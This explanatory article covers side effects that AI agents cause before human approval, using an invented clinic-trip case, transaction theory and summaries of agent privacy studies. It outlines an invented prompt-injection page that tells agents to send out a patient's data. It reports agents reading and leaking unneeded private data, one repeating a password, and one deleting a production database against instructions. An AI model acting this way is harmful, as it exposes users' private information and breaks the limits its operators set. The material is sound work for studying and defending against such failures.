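# Side effects that occur before human approval in staged AI agent workflows

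## What an agent does before a person approves

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that uses other software to complete tasks. It can search a mailbox, look up fares, fill in a web page or edit code. Many agents operate in a staged workflow, in which the agent prepares an action and a person later decides whether it takes effect. A draft is the prepared but unapproved result, such as an unsent email, a filled cart or a proposed code edit. The commit point is the moment when someone approves the draft and it takes effect. Preparing a draft takes a series of actions, many of which reach other people's computers. A pre-commit side effect is any change these actions make outside the draft before the commit point, including a change in what someone else knows.

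### Tool calls

The model only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes how the developer lists the available operations and the model writes a structured request for one of them, such as a search of a mailbox for certain words. This request is a tool call. Other software, the runtime, carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes either another request or its final answer. One sentence from a user can lead to a long series of tool calls.

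If a developer's own program runs an agent's tool calls, the developer can make it pause for a person's approval before any of them. On Anthropic's platform, however, web searches usually run on Anthropic's servers. A single request may trigger several searches, and the developer's program normally receives information about them only after they have finished. The developer can still ask the user to approve the model's answer, but the queries have already been sent by then.

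Someone can correct a chatbot's misstatement, but an agent's actions have effects that outlast the conversation. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues in its case for agents that sometimes decline to act, an early irreversible step can limit what anyone can correct later.

### Why people want to see a draft first

Staging is appealing because it gives the person something definite to judge. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts two ways of giving an agent work. In the first, the agent receives full credentials and the instruction "fix grades and notify everyone", and the students, grades and recipients are determined only as it works. In the second, the agent prepares an exact proposal, such as publishing a specific makeup quiz to a specific student between set times. A person approves only that proposal, and a program checks that nothing has changed before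 carrying it out. The person can refuse with a click and doesn't need to foresee every way a loose instruction could go wrong.

The slides open with a case from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, after being told repeatedly to change nothing. The data turned out to be recoverable. No human had seen the exact database command before it ran. Rejecting that command would have prevented all the damage, because none occurred before it ran.

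Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists separate tools for searching threads, reading a thread, creating a draft and sending a message, so a developer can require a person's approval for sending and let the other tools run without it. In the live product, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, except in a setting called Auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the company often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase.

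Reading tends to be restricted less than other actions. In the UT Austin slides, agents read automatically, with limited credentials. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system for agents that work alongside a person, doesn't ask anyone before running actions that its developers class as always reversible, such as scrolling a page. Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed is sensible but incomplete, because, as *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out, a call that changes nothing can still inform whoever receives it. An observer is anyone or anything outside the draft that receives or records what the agent does. A disclosure occurs when information reaches an observer who did not have it before.

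### An invented trip to a clinic

The following case is invented. Dana lives in Denver and works for a company that uses Google Workspace for email. She has an appointment at an oncology clinic in Minneapolis in three weeks, and she asks an agent to arrange the trip and draft an email asking her manager for two days' leave.

The agent reads Dana's mailbox and calendar and finds the appointment letter. It searches the web for the clinic, looks up fares and holds a seat on a morning flight. It types her passenger details into the booking form of a coach company that runs from the airport to the clinic, but doesn't submit the form. It saves the leave request as a draft email in her work mailbox. Then it shows her the itinerary and the email and asks whether to pay, submit and send. Dana says no, because she has meanwhile decided to seek treatment nearer home and would rather not mention it at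 work at all.

| Step | Who learned something | What it used up or reserved | What copy remains | Does the refusal undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mailbox and calendar | The company running the agent: the appointment letter, Dana's schedule | Model use that someone pays for | The retrieved messages, stored with the chat | No. Dana would have to delete the chat |
| Searches for the clinic | A search company: someone around Denver is looking up an oncology clinic | The search company's computing capacity | The query, in any log the company keeps | No |
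| Queries fares | A booking service and airlines: route, date, one adult | Their computing capacity | The query, in any logs they keep | No |
| Holds a seat | The booking service and one airline: name, birth date, gender, phone, email | One seat, until the hold expires | An unpaid order in Dana's name | In part. The seat returns to sale at the deadline; the airline still has the details |
| Types details into the coach form | Possibly the coach company, if its page sends text before anyone presses submit | Little or nothing | Possibly a half-finished form on the company's server | It prevents submission and retrieves nothing already sent |
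| Saves the email draft | The email provider; possibly the employer's administrators | A little storage | The draft and any autosaved versions | It prevents sending. The draft stays until someone deletes it, and a copy may outlast that |
| Asks for approval | Dana: the itinerary and the email | Dana's attention | A record of her answer, if the runtime keeps one | Her refusal stops the payment, the submission and the sending |

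Here, "undo" means restoring an earlier state exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for this. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. Dana's refusal stops the agent from going further but doesn't write anything back. The seat returns to sale because the airline's rules release it.

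### Four kinds of side effect

The steps an agent takes before approval produce four kinds of side effects: they disclose information, use up resources, leave stored copies and change the state of outside systems. A single step can produce all four, as holding the seat does.

Each outside company an agent contacts learns different things about the user. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into narrower queries when it uses outside search companies. It may pass on the user's general location and draw on saved memories, so when a vegan asks only about nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. OpenAI withholds the IP address and account information. In Dana's case, a search company would therefore receive a query about an oncology clinic with no account attached. The sample fare query in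 *Holding Orders and Paying Later*, a guide from the flight-booking software company Duffel, contains only the origin, destination, date and type of passenger. The guide's sample order for holding a seat contains the passenger's name, title, gender, birth date, phone number and email address, so the airline knows who is flying but not why. For Dana, disclosure to the coach company is the worst, because its form links her name to a stop at the clinic.

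An agent may share more information than the task needs. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may send the app relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user's settings permit, relevant memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. If Dana's agent had booked through such an app, it might have sent the reason for the trip along with the date. The address of a request can also reveal information by itself. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a lookup that the runtime routes to an oncology collection, which discloses the topic even if the query is empty. Besides the company that answers the request, their list of observers includes network operators, who can see destinations and timing even when encryption hides the content, and other customers of a shared system, who may notice delays or traces in its temporary storage.

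Consumption covers money, stock and other people's computing capacity. The search engine and the fare service both process requests for Dana without making a sale. The seat is on hold, which means it is reserved temporarily and will be released unless someone confirms it. Duffel recommends holds for this kind of staging and gives the example of a business traveller whose manager has yet to approve the trip. If nobody pays by the deadline, the airline releases the seat, but by then another traveller who wanted it may have booked something else. OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*, an archived entry in a security foundation's catalogue of automated attacks, describes the same mechanism on a larger scale, where attackers keep reserving goods, rooms or flight seats without buying them and leave none for other customers. Holding one seat for one patient has a trivial effect, but many agents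 each holding a seat or two while their users decide might have a larger one, even if nobody intends harm.

A free hold is not always available either. US rules (eCFR, *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*) give airlines two options for reservations made at least a week before departure: hold the quoted fare without payment for at least 24 hours, or allow cancellation without penalty for the same period. If an airline offers only the second, Dana's agent might have to buy the ticket to secure the fare. If Dana then refused, the agent would have to cancel the ticket and get a refund. An action meant to offset an earlier one, like this cancellation, is called a compensation.

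Unlike a disclosure, a stored copy can go unread, and whoever holds it can delete it. Anthropic stores the data that Claude retrieves from a user's Gmail or calendar alongside the chat, and deletes it when the user deletes the chat. For business customers, OpenAI records all app calls in its compliance logs. Google Vault lets an organisation's administrators retain and search employees' mail. Google's *Vault search FAQ* gives administrators separate search terms for excluding autosaved drafts and discarded ones, since an ordinary search can return both. If Dana's employer uses Vault, an administrator could find the leave request even though she never sent it and has since discarded it.

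Changes to outside state alter records that other people or programs keep using, such as the unpaid order in the airline's system or the new draft in the mailbox. Anthropic's Gmail tools can also create filters, and a filter that an agent set up while preparing something would keep sorting mail after the user had refused the rest. Software can clean up some of these changes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for a case close to Dana's, in which an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. A program, rather than a person, decides the commit point. It holds the email until the bookings have gone through, and if one of them fails it cancels the others. But the reservations go to the airline and the hotel immediately, so both companies see them before the commit point, and the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

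### Ordinary operation and prompt injection

The agent did what Dana asked for her trip, and each disclosure served the task. Many users wouldn't mind any of these disclosures. Whether they harmed Dana depends on what she wanted to keep private and from whom, and the agent could hardly have known that she would change her mind.

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as coming from an outsider who wants the model to do something the user did not ask for. Suppose (this too is invented) that a page of visitor information about the clinic tells travel assistants to put the patient's birth date and diagnosis into their next web request, addressed to a site that the page's author controls. If Dana's agent complies, the data leaves during the search step, and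 her later refusal can't stop it, just as it can't stop the ordinary search query.

In both cases the agent acts before a person approves. A limit on what it may send, and to whom, can help with either. A filter for hostile instructions doesn't help with the ordinary trip, which contains none.

The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes agents that do damage by accident, such as by deleting the wrong files, from agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, and he worries more about the second kind. Accidents involve no attacker, so they belong with ordinary operation. Dana's trip involved neither an accident nor an attack, but an airline still had her name and a company mailbox still held her leave request.

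### What has already happened when the agent asks

Poor human review is a real problem, but it is separate from side effects that occur before approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every agent action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, and Willison makes the same complaint about asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But even if Dana reads every line of the proposal, understands it and gives the answer that serves her best, the search company still has the query.

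By the time an agent asks for approval, it may already have caused side effects. A refusal can prevent some from going further, others need a second action to offset them, and some cannot be undone. An approval screen may be little help in identifying these effects. Cloudscape, a published set of design guidelines for software interfaces, recommends showing the user the proposed changes, their potential effects and whether they are permanent before execution. For Dana, that would mean showing the fare, the coach ticket and the text of the email, but not necessarily the requests and reservations the agent had already made to produce them.

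Designers choose where to place the commit point, and a workflow can have more than one. When ChatGPT helps with a restaurant booking, it may ask permission to share the user's name and email address with the reservation company before filling in those fields, so the user can refuse before the company receives them. The user confirms the booking itself separately.

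## Theory: what rejecting a draft can and cannot undo

Rejecting a draft can undo an earlier step only if a person or program can still restore the previous state. In the 1970s and 1980s, database researchers worked out when this is possible, because banks and airlines needed computers that could abandon a half-finished operation without corrupting their records. Their theory deals mainly with changes to records. Information that outsiders learn before the rejection needs a separate argument, which researchers have only recently made for AI agents.

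### Rollback and real actions

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as a single unit. If the transaction commits, all the changes take effect, and if it aborts, none of them do. A bank transfer is the usual example, since the withdrawal should not happen without the deposit. In a database, a program decides when to commit.

A database can abort a transaction because it keeps a log. Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, described write-ahead logging, in which the software saves what it needs to undo a change before it overwrites the stored record. According to Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, a typical log entry includes the old and new values of whatever changed. To abort, the database goes through the transaction's entries and restores the old values, which is called rollback.

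Rollback works cleanly only on changes that no other transaction has used. Suppose one transaction raises an account's balance, another reads the new balance and approves a loan, and then the first transaction aborts. Undoing the first transaction would mean undoing the loan too, which may already have committed. Gray's remedy is to hide a transaction's changes from all other transactions until it commits, which is partly why an aborted transaction leaves nothing behind.

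Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it once it has happened, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings. Ordinary database updates are "protected", meaning the system can undo them and must do so after an abort. In his illustration, Theseus undid his journey into the Labyrinth by following his string back out, but he could not undo killing the Minotaur.

A system should defer real actions by recording them and performing them only after the transaction commits. Staged workflows follow the same rule, except that a person decides when to commit. If Dana refuses to send the leave request, nobody has to undo the sending, because it never happened.

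But deferral works only when the rest of the job doesn't need the action's result. The agent can finish the leave request without sending it, but it can't show Dana a current fare without asking somebody for one. If the runtime held back the fare query until she had approved the itinerary, there would be no itinerary to approve. Because a single approval at the end can't prevent a request whose answer is already in the draft, the agent could ask her before it sent the query, or use data already on her device.

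### Compensation instead of rollback

In 1981, Gray gave the example of a human travel agent who arranges flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer. Customers often cancel, but each booking is a finished transaction with a separate company, so the travel agent can't abort it alone and has to compensate with another transaction, such as a cancellation. Gray compares this to contract law, where the parties repair a bad deal with a further deal or in court.

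Gray proposes that the software log each booking along with how to offset it. Users should be able to read this log to see what has happened and what still needs reversing. An approval screen that shows only the draft doesn't meet this requirement. Gray suggests that where no program can compensate for a booking, the software might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned the idea into a general method for long-lived transactions, which may run for hours or days because they handle a lot of data or pause for a user's input. A workflow that waits for Dana's approval fits this description. If such a transaction kept every record it touched locked until it committed, everyone else who needed those records would have to wait.

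A saga divides the long transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ. Each step commits by itself, and its results are visible to others immediately. The programmer also writes compensations R₁ to Rₙ₋₁, one for each step except the last. The system guarantees that it will either run every step or stop after some step Tⱼ and run the compensations in reverse order, from Rⱼ to R₁.

Suppose Dana's agent had held the flight seat (T₁), reserved a place on the coach (T₂) and planned to pay for both (T₃). If she refuses before the payment, the sequence is T₁, T₂, R₂, R₁, so the system cancels the coach reservation and then the hold on the seat. If she objects only to the coach, the system can return to a save point (the state it stored after T₁) and look for another coach while the seat stays on hold. The last step needs no compensation because the saga ends when that step commits, which makes it a good place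 for the action that is hardest to reverse.

A compensation often leaves the records different from how they were before. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations when Dana's agent adds one, and another traveller then makes it 42. If Dana refuses approval, restoring the old figure of 40 would drop the other traveller's reservation from the count. The compensation has to subtract one instead, leaving 41. Garcia-Molina and Salem use an airline example like this to explain why a compensation can't simply restore a saved value.

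Compensation also doesn't extend to everyone who acted on a step before it was undone. In the version of sagas that lets steps run in parallel, one step may read data that another has written, and the system can compensate for the writer without first compensating for the reader. A traveller who saw that the flight was full and booked with another airline isn't part of the saga.

The compensation itself may fail if it has a bug or needs a file that no longer exists. The system can then neither finish the saga nor cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying alternative code or asking a programmer to step in, which they concede is inelegant. They also accept that some actions, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation. For a cheque, they propose telling the bank to stop the payment, and for a letter, sending a second letter that explains the problem. A prompt stop order keeps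 the money in the account, but the second letter undoes less because the recipient still knows what the first one said.

### Reserving before deciding

Try-confirm-cancel is a way of designing services so that cancellation is routine. In the "try" step, each service reserves a resource. "Confirm" makes the reservation final and "cancel" releases it. Pardon and Pautasso's *Atomic Distributed Transactions* applies the pattern across several web services without extending HTTP. The design assumes that every service supports the pattern. If a restaurant's website offers only a "book now" button, an agent can't hold a table provisionally. It must either wait for approval or book the table and cancel it later if the draft is rejected.

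According to Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol*, the resources stay reserved until someone confirms or cancels the reservation, and cancelling returns them to the inventory. Oracle's *About Transaction Timeout* adds a deadline after which unconfirmed reservations lapse. Each service has its own deadline, so some may confirm a transaction that has timed out at others. If Dana approved the itinerary too late, she could get the flight but not the coach.

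Reserving a seat can turn other travellers away even if the reservation is later cancelled successfully. Sagas are designed to avoid locking records for hours, but a hold is still a small lock, on one seat rather than the whole flight. Releasing the seat later doesn't help a traveller who has already booked elsewhere.

The average number of seats on hold equals the number of new holds per day multiplied by the length of each hold in days, a relation known as Little's law. Suppose agents place four holds a day on a flight and each lasts 24 hours. On average, four seats are unavailable at any moment. If three in four users refuse the booking, three of those seats are held for people who will not buy them. Cutting the hold to six hours reduces the average to one seat, but it also leaves each user only six hours to decide.

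Whether holding seats hurts anyone depends on how full the flight is. Four held seats on a half-empty plane displace nobody, but if they are the last four before a holiday, the airline may lose a sale and another traveller may lose a seat, even though the user who rejected the draft has paid nothing and considers the matter closed.

### What an observer keeps

Seats and reservations can at least be restored to something close to their earlier state, but information that an outsider has seen cannot be taken back. Mohammadi and colleagues model this difference by studying speculative calls, which are tool calls that a runtime makes before the agent knows whether it will need the results. Because outside services are slow, the runtime guesses what the agent will need next and sends the requests while the model is still working. A speculative call is a ghost tool call if an outside observer can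 see it and the agent then abandons it.

In their paper, "commit" means that the runtime has chosen a branch, one of several courses the agent might take. A program makes this choice without human approval, so applying the model to Dana's refusal takes an extra step.

The issued trace, S, is the ordered list of all the calls that the runtime sends. The committed trace, C, contains only those calls in S whose results or side effects the runtime ends up using. For an observer i, Oᵢ(S) is the part of S that this observer can recover, and Oᵢ(C) is what the same observer would have seen if the runtime had sent only the calls in C from the start. The marginal exposure is the difference between them:

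Δᵢ = Oᵢ(S) ∖ Oᵢ(C)

This is everything the observer received that it would not have received without the speculation.

For the clinic trip, imagine that the runtime sends three calls while the model is still planning:

- e₁, a web search for "oncology clinic Minneapolis address"
- e₂, a fare query for one adult from Denver to Minneapolis
- e₃, a web search for "time off work during chemotherapy"

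The last is a guess that the leave request might need background. Dana asked for two days and gave no reason for a longer absence, so the agent never uses the result. S is therefore e₁, e₂, e₃, and C is e₁, e₂.

| Observer | What it received, Oᵢ(S) | What the used calls alone would have shown, Oᵢ(C) | Marginal exposure, Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | e₁ and e₃ | e₁ | e₃ |
| Booking service | e₂ | e₂ | Nothing, unless it records when the query arrived |
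| Network operator that can't read the contents | Destination, time and size of all three | Destination, time and size of e₁ and e₂ | Destination, time and size of e₃, and any change in the timing of the others |

Removing the unused calls from S may not give Oᵢ(C), because speculation can also change the traces of the calls that remain. In the booking service's entry, for example, the fare query may arrive a few seconds earlier than it would without speculation. Extra requests can also affect retries, rate limits and the contents of a cache, which is temporary storage that speeds up repeated lookups.

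Mohammadi and colleagues define the inference advantage to measure how much an observer can learn from the extra calls. It is how much more likely someone is to identify a sensitive fact from Oᵢ(S) than from Oᵢ(C). A visitor or a delivery driver might search for the clinic's address, but the search about chemotherapy suggests a patient with a job. The agent guessed this without Dana saying it. Suppose an analyst at the search company could correctly identify the searcher as a patient 50% of the time from e₁ alone and 80% of the time from both searches. The inference advantage would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

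### Why a later decision can't erase it

Mohammadi and colleagues' "no commit-time erasure" result assumes that the ghost tool call revealed something to the observer, and that the observer stores what it receives outside the runtime's control. Under these assumptions, no rule that runs only after the runtime has chosen a branch can remove the call from what the observer has already seen, because such a rule can change only what the runtime controls. For example, the runtime can discard the answer to e₃ and delete its own copy of the query, but the search company's log still contains the query.

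Stated this way, the result is nearly a tautology, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption about storage. It is still useful because it rules out tempting designs that clean up the agent's records after the fact.

The argument requires only a decision made after the call and an observer whose records the decider doesn't control. It therefore applies to a person's refusal as well as a program's, provided that the observer keeps its record. For example, neither Dana nor the runtime can remove e₃ from the search company's log.

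Dana's refusal does change the comparison. The runtime counted e₁ and e₂ as useful because their results went into the itinerary. Once she rejects the whole itinerary, they have served no purpose either, and the natural comparison is with a trip the agent never began to prepare. The observers would then have received nothing, so the exposure is all of Oᵢ(S), including the calls that worked as intended. An agent that never speculates makes no ghost tool calls, but it still causes this larger exposure when its draft is rejected.

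A refusal can also increase exposure. If Dana replies that she wants an earlier flight, the agent sends another round of queries, and the observers keep both rounds.

A check that runs before a call leaves can prevent a disclosure that a later refusal can't undo. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a monitor placed in front of every outgoing call can keep forbidden information out of Δᵢ. The proof holds only if no call, log or cache bypasses the monitor and its labels correctly identify what is sensitive. When the monitor rewrites a call or answers it from a local substitute, the new version must also omit the forbidden information. They also treat the company that runs the model as trusted. In Dana's case, that company could receive the appointment letter before the monitor had anything to check.

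### Reading has side effects too

The other proposition from Mohammadi and colleagues, "Read-only is not observation-free", formalizes their point that a call can inform an observer without changing anything. If an observer can see any part of a call, limiting an agent to read-only tools doesn't guarantee privacy. A single counterexample proves this, and e₃ is one, because it changes nothing in anyone's account but gives the search company the word "chemotherapy".

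A call can disclose information through its text and destination, and also through metadata such as its timing, size and number of retries. But a read doesn't necessarily disclose anything. If a program on Dana's laptop opens a file stored there and no outsider can see the operation or a record of it, there may be no observer.

Reads can have side effects in databases too. A rollback log can omit reads because they change no data that would need to be restored. But Gray lists "reads are writes" among the problems of an alternative design that keeps successive versions of each record with their times. In that design, reading a record moves its timestamp forward, so a program that reads a million records also updates a million timestamps.

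The web's rules are similar. RFC 9110, the 2022 HTTP standard, classes certain request methods as "safe", including GET, which browsers use to fetch a page. A method is safe if the client neither asks for nor expects a change of state on the server. This definition covers only what the client can fairly be held responsible for, so the server may still change or record something. The standard's own examples are a server that logs every request, which might eventually fill its storage, and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser's account.

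Some sites don't follow the convention. In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked. Some web applications used ordinary links for actions such as "delete", and users reportedly lost data when the accelerator followed those links. Jason Fried of 37signals, whose organiser Backpack was affected, warned that the accelerator also bypassed the "Are you sure?" boxes. Those boxes appeared only when a person clicked, and the accelerator requested the address without clicking.

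The evidence comes from reports by users and developers, and the applications were at fault because they used GET for such actions, contrary to the HTTP rules of the time. Still, the people who lost data had an approval step and never got to use it. An agent that automatically follows links because they are "only reads" depends on every site having followed those rules.

Mohammadi and colleagues compare speculative calls to Spectre, a family of attacks on computer processors that researchers disclosed in 2018. When a processor wrongly predicts which instructions come next, it discards the results of running them, but that work leaves traces in its cache. An attacker can recover secrets by timing access to the cache.

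### Objections

The claim of no commit-time erasure depends on the observer keeping its record, and some observers must delete theirs. A search company might sign a contract to erase queries within a day, or as soon as it learns that the user has refused. If it complies, Dana's refusal can lead to the removal of the record, so the claim must be narrowed from "nobody can erase this" to "a refusal can't erase this by itself".

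That is a real concession, but the deletion is more like a compensation than a rollback. Another party carries it out, and Dana usually can't check that it happened. Deleting the record also doesn't reverse anything the company has already done with it, such as choosing an advertisement or passing the query to a partner. A promise to delete is more useful the sooner the deletion happens, and most useful if the company never stores the query.

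An agent discloses nothing to an observer that already has the same facts. If the clinic's appointment letter arrived in the mailbox that the agent reads, the email provider was storing it before the agent did anything, and the agent's reading it tells the provider almost nothing about Dana's health. Sending the information to a company that didn't have it is still a disclosure, however trustworthy the company is. Even a provider that has the letter may learn something new from the agent's draft, such as that Dana means to ask for two days off.

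Many disclosures are also too slight to matter. Plenty of people fly from Denver to Minneapolis, so the fare query reveals almost nothing about anyone's health, and its inference advantage for that question must be close to zero. The proposition establishes that the observer keeps some information, but that information may be small and may never be used. Requiring approval before every harmless lookup would make the agent tiresome for little benefit.

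Small disclosures can add up, but only for an observer who sees several of them. In the worked example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The runtime searches for tenants' rights and nearby apartments, and asks a separate service about personal loans. The search company can infer that the user may be moving, but only the loan service sees the question about money, so the two would need to share data to connect them. The experiments on abandoned requests provide some measurements of how much observers can infer in practice.

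The last objection is that exact reversal doesn't matter if compensation leaves the person no worse off. This is often true for money. A traveller who gets a full and prompt refund has little reason to care that the bank statement now shows two entries instead of none. In Gray's example, the remedy for underpaying a worker is to pay the missing amount. Requiring exact reversal in such cases would rule out many convenient and harmless workflows.

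However, compensation may not reach everyone affected. Dana's refund doesn't help the traveller who couldn't buy the seat while she held it. When information has been disclosed, a payment can make up for some of the consequences, but it can't make the observer forget. Trying to retract the information can even disclose more. The search company received the clinic query without an account attached, so if Dana asked the company to delete it, she would have to identify it as hers.

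## Experiments on private data the agent reads

Dana's agent read her appointment letter before it contacted any airline. Her approval can protect the letter's contents only if a leak shows up in the draft and hasn't already happened. Several research groups have tested how agents handle private data. None of the experiments below had a person approving drafts, but most recorded both the agent's final output and the steps before it, which is enough to work out what a reviewer who saw only the draft could have noticed.

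### The path of a document after the agent opens it

A model can use a document only if the text is in its input, or context. When the model outputs a request for the appointment letter, the runtime fetches it from the mailbox and adds it to the context. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company now has a copy of the letter. The runtime usually resends the whole context at each later step, including the letter, even when the step only involves choosing a flight. Many providers cache the repeated part to reduce processing.

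Some systems divide the work among several agents. A coordinating agent might assign the flights to one agent and the leave request to another, and paste the letter into its instructions to both. An agent with long-term memory may save a note about the appointment for later conversations. The runtime may also log every tool call and its results for debugging.

| Copy | Who may be able to see it | What happens if Dana refuses the draft |
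|---|---|---|
| The letter in the model's context | The company running the agent and the model provider | It stays with the conversation |
| The cached context | The model provider | It expires on the provider's schedule |
| Instructions to other agents | Whoever runs those agents | They stay in those agents' contexts and records |
| A note in long-term memory | The agent in later tasks, and the company running it | It stays until Dana or a program deletes it |
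| Log entries | Developers, administrators and sometimes an outside logging company | They stay for as long as the log's owner keeps them |

All these copies remain after a refusal unless a developer has written a step to clean them up, and that step can delete only the copies the developer controls. Deleting the original letter doesn't remove them either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, lists what the deletion of a medical record would have to cover. The list includes cached prompts, messages between agents, summaries, embeddings (numerical versions of a text that software uses for searching) and any add-on to the model trained on the data.

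### Private facts that end up in the draft

A reviewer has the best chance of catching a leak when the agent copies a private fact into the text it is preparing. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova et al., 2025) measured how often this happens by giving web-browsing agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with an invented chat, email thread or set of notes that mixed facts the agent needed with sensitive ones it didn't. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change based on a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. It approved the change and mentioned the absence in its comment.

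GPT-4o checked the text of every action for the sensitive facts. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked these facts in about 10% of tasks and those running on GPT-4o mini in 46%, with four other models in between. Adding instructions that listed the sensitive categories and gave worked examples lowered the rates to between 6% and 18%. Task completion also fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, mostly because the agents refused harmless requests. Leaks were more common in longer texts. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that called for adding a product to a wishlist.

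A reviewer could have noticed most of these leaks, because they were in text that the agent typed or posted. Dana would probably spot the word "oncology" in an email to her manager, but she would have to read the whole email, and a single sentence in a long post is easy to miss. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried having a model check the final output, but the results were unsatisfactory. Dana may do better than a model because she knows what she wants to keep private and from whom.

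### Unneeded reading behind a clean draft

*AgentDAM* gave the agent the private text at the start, so it couldn't measure what an agent chooses to open. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice with 1,182 invented tasks in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Agents built on ten models had the same eight tools for searching records, opening files and sending messages, and nobody attacked the agents. The researchers decided in advance which data each task required, counting an item as required only if an agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it. A program then searched the tools' results for listed items that the task didn't require.

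Agents running on the smallest Llama model read sensitive data they didn't need in 7% of tasks, compared with 52% for agents on Claude Sonnet 4. Agents on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did so in 48% and 21% of tasks. Models that completed more tasks tended to read more unneeded sensitive data, but GPT-5.1 did so less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4, though each completed about 86% of the tasks.

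In one case, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 had to email a project update to a colleague. While doing so, it opened a file whose name indicated that it contained server information and passwords, and read an administrator password. The agent left the password out of its answer, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object. When the researchers then asked about the file, the agent repeated the password. In another case, the agent needed two laboratory results and could have requested only those two fields, but it requested the patient's whole record, including a national identity number and a home address. It then reported only the two results.

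Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4 implies that in about 64% of the cases where the model read too much, its final answer disclosed none of the extra data they checked for. Approving or rejecting those answers would not have changed what the agent had already read.

Instructions reduce over-reading but don't eliminate it. A prompt that named the protected categories cut over-reading from 21% to 12% of tasks for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what the tools can return and checking each call before it runs, because cleaning up the context afterwards "cannot undo prior acquisition". *GapLeak* (2026) supports this with tests in which websites gave web agents manipulated guidance. Agents that lacked information turned to more sensitive sources they had no permission to use, and instructions to use only what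 the task required reduced the disclosures only partly.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation much like Dana's. A fictional user, Emma, asks her agent to tell her manager that she is sick. The agent queries her contacts, calendar and email, and the results include fertility appointments and messages about IVF. Across 62 such tasks and seven models, the final output leaked inappropriate information in 24% to 40% of tasks, and something inappropriate happened at some stage in 82% to 94%.

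A reviewer could have caught the leaks in the final output but few of the others. Most of the violations came from Emma's own requests, which included unnecessary information, and from tools that returned too much, so the higher range doesn't show that agents overreach in nine tasks out of ten. Emma can't see what her calendar sent back, and a more careful model wouldn't fix a calendar tool that returns every appointment in full.

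### What agents pass to each other

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) compared leaks of private data in final outputs with leaks in the messages and memory that agents share. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work and ran them on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agents needed three. If any other field appeared anywhere, even in paraphrase, it counted as a leak.

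| Where the leak appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory the two agents shared | 46.7% |
| Messages or shared memory, with a clean final output | 41.7% |

The bottom row contains the runs that a reviewer of the output would have passed. In one healthcare example, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent, then returned an unobjectionable appointment confirmation. About 61% of the two-agent runs that leaked anywhere had a clean output. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that checking only outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all two-agent runs, including those that leaked nothing.

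Half the tasks included an attack, but ordinary delegation was enough to cause leaks. Messages leaked private data in 69.3% of the runs without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. These figures don't support the paper's claim that attacks partly explain the high rate in messages. The rate also depends on the set-up. In a smaller test without attacks, four popular toolkits for building agents leaked data through messages in 28% to 35% of runs.

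The experiment also tested a filter that removed sensitive data from final outputs, much as a person editing the draft would. The filter cut leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1%, but the rate in messages and memory stayed at 31%. When the researchers applied similar filtering to messages and memory in 120 tasks, leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents completed 73.9% of the tasks, down from 78.6%, mostly because some tasks required data the filter had removed.

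A message between two agents may disclose nothing if one company runs both, but if another company runs the worker, a new party can see the message. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents also put unneeded sensitive data into calls to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks. Experiments on outside requests that the agent later abandons cover such calls in more detail.

### Invented records and model graders

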